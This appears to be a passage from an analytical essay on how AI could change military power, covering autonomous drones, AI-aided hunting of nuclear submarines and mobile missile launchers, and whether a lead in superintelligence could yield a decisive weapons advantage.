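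Computing power on board is another limit. To see the same detail at twice the distance without narrowing its view, a camera needs four times as many pixels, and the work of searching each image rises roughly in proportion. Davis calculated that a small drone could power a data-centre chip for about ten seconds. Powering it for a twenty-minute flight would require chips to be 120 times as efficient. That is about seven doublings, or 14 years if efficiency doubled every two years. It may happen much sooner, because developers are also fitting the same ability into smaller networks. Ships and large aircraft can already carry bigger computers.

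Success in cyber tests is therefore weak evidence that full autonomy is close. GPT-6.2 Astra had 15 hours and the computing power of a data centre to break into Zero Energy, while a drone may have a few seconds and only as much computing power as its battery can support. The strongest models could still help indirectly, by writing the drones' software and generating images to train their neural networks. This is probably the quickest way for the progress of 2026 to reach the battlefield, and outsiders would see only rising hit rates.

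The enemy would respond with decoys, its own autonomous interceptors and attacks on the lorries and depots that launch the drones. Decoys become more useful when no person checks the target. A commander who has launched 1,000 weapons without communication links also cannot call them back. Uncrewed aircraft and submarines from rival states might react to one another in ways nobody intended and start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, raise this risk about AI that already exists.

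If Ukraine began training fewer drone pilots while its monthly hits kept rising, that would be an early sign that software was replacing them. Another sign would be a series of successful attacks on moving vehicles beyond the reach of any cable or radio relay. Attacks on fixed targets at that distance are weaker evidence, since a Shahed can hit those using ordinary navigation.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

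A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making sure some of its weapons would survive one. It can put missiles in hardened silos, or hide them on submarines and on lorries that move around. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber, a political scientist, and Daryl Press, Biddle's critic over the Gulf War, argue that both methods are becoming less reliable.

More accurate missiles have made silos more vulnerable. Lieber and Press calculated that an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a strongly built silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For a submarine-launched missile, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Better sensors threaten hidden weapons. Lieber and Press gave the example of North Korea, a small country where radar satellites and drones could watch much of the road network.

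AI would help by searching data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones for faint signs of a launcher or a submarine. The speed of this search matters because the area where a moving target could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, and within about 220 after ten minutes. Roads and hills would reduce both areas.

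Faster analysis cannot remove the whole delay between finding a launcher and hitting it, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. An attacker would have to keep watching the launcher during the flight, or fire from much closer. Submarines are even harder to track, since radio waves and light hardly penetrate seawater. A day after a sighting, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres, three-quarters the area of the United Kingdom.

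The attacker also has to find nearly every launcher. The table shows the attacker's odds against a force of 100 hidden launchers, if each survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a search that found and destroyed 95 per cent of the launchers would almost certainly leave enough missiles to destroy several cities. Losses would not be fully independent, because a warning to the defender could save most of the force at once, while an attack that stopped launch orders from reaching the crews could disable all of it. Cyber attack might therefore threaten nuclear forces more than better sensors do, which is why states try to keep their nuclear command systems off other networks.

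The political scientist James Fearon makes the broader case against a disarming strike in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A great many things would have to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender also has many cheap replies, such as using decoys and choosing patrol routes at random so that there is no pattern to learn. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle weapons into an enemy's cities instead.

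Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which goes further. Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could reliably combine data from so many sensors into the complete picture a disarming strike needs. Such results usually concern the hardest cases or exact answers, and AI often finds good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in general. But a nuclear attacker has unusually little use for an approximate answer, so Geist's argument is stronger for a disarming strike than for hunting tanks.

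Lieber and Press are more convincing about small nuclear forces than about large ones. A state with a few dozen launchers and poor air defences has reason to worry about better sensors. Russia has far more territory and more weapons, and its submarines can stay in home waters, protected by its own navy.

If a navy could no longer hide its missile submarines, it would lose a core competence in Hundley's sense without any fighting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that even before that happened, a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that what leaders believe about the technology can matter more than what it can do.

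Nuclear states know more about their own weaknesses than outsiders do, so their behaviour is the best early sign that their forces are becoming vulnerable. They might send launchers out of their bases more often in peacetime, keep more submarines at sea, or prepare to launch when they detect an attack, before any missile lands. They might also build more warheads, but that is harder to interpret because it can also reflect ambition or a response to missile defences.

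### A lead in weapons research

The broadest claim is that whoever leads in advanced AI will be able to invent all these weapons first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". The paper compares a country that alone had it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Schmidt has a commercial interest in military AI through his drone company.

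Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, for instance with a cyber weapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that deterrent too, for instance by detecting its rivals' submarines or stopping their missiles.

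*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony that draws on a RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, lists a similar possibility first. This is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Mitre treats it as one possibility among several, and notes that military innovation has historically favoured countries that adopt a technology well over those that invent it. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (James Black, 2026) likewise expects the military balance to depend on organisation and doctrine as well as technology.

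Even people who take the claim seriously have trouble saying what the winning weapon would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open research question and opposes racing for such an advantage. It also points out that a state that wants one particular capability might be able to pursue it more safely than by building superintelligence and hoping it turns out well.

Manufacturing would slow most weapons that might give one side a sudden lead. In Fearon's example, an AI works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small decisions, and an armed force would then have to learn to use the swarms, facing all the barriers the US military has already met. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design, three to test and five to build and bring into service. If AI made the design stage 100 times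 faster, the total would fall from ten years to about eight. If AI also halved the other two stages, the total would be about four years, a large advantage that would still leave rivals time to respond. A cyber weapon needs no factory, so it is the best candidate for a sudden lead.

Real tests are hard to replace, even with AI. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and now checks its arsenal partly with computer simulations, but it could build those simulations only because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests. AI can improve such simulations, but it has much less data to work with for an event that has never happened, such as a full Russian attack against a missile defence.

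The lead might also be short. Scharre estimates that American models are about three months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a small gap at the present pace of weapons development, but if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years do now. This is the most serious argument for a decisive advantage, and it depends on research speeding up much more than factories and testing could.

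America's four-year nuclear monopoly is a useful comparison for a lead in superintelligence. The bomb was a decisive weapon, but the United States had only two at the end of 1945 and about 50 in 1948, when the Soviet Union, which had none, blockaded West Berlin. American leaders did not use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to give up its own programme. A government with superintelligence might be more ruthless and would perhaps have subtler means of coercion, but it would still have to turn its lead in technology into weapons in quantity, and then into a threat that others believe.

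Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage an AI project before it produced a decisive lead, through cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". If they are right, a rival could prevent a strategic monopoly, at some risk of war. They note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

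Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country even if its rival won the AI race. Before 1945, the stronger side could win a war between great powers even if it cared less about the outcome. But a conflict between nuclear powers is like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet none of its far stronger neighbours can safely invade it. Faster economic growth from AI would not make such an invasion safe.

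His argument is weaker when the AI has no clear limits. He admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, or to one that could detect every attempt to smuggle a bomb. Nuclear deterrence also protects a state's homeland better than its other interests. A country with subnuclear dominance might win a war over an island or a sea lane if its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep it. An AI lead could therefore decide the wars that great powers are most likely to fight, even if it did not let one conquer another.

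The time between a new design and a weapon in service would be the best early measure of whether AI research is becoming military power. The US copy of the Shahed went from contract to combat in less than a year, but it was a cheap drone based on an existing one. If a state fielded thousands of a complex new weapon, such as a submarine-hunting drone, within a year or two of designing it, factories and testing would be delaying new weapons less than they do now. If successive AI models kept producing better designs while new missiles and ships still took ten years to arrive, factories and testing would still be holding them back.
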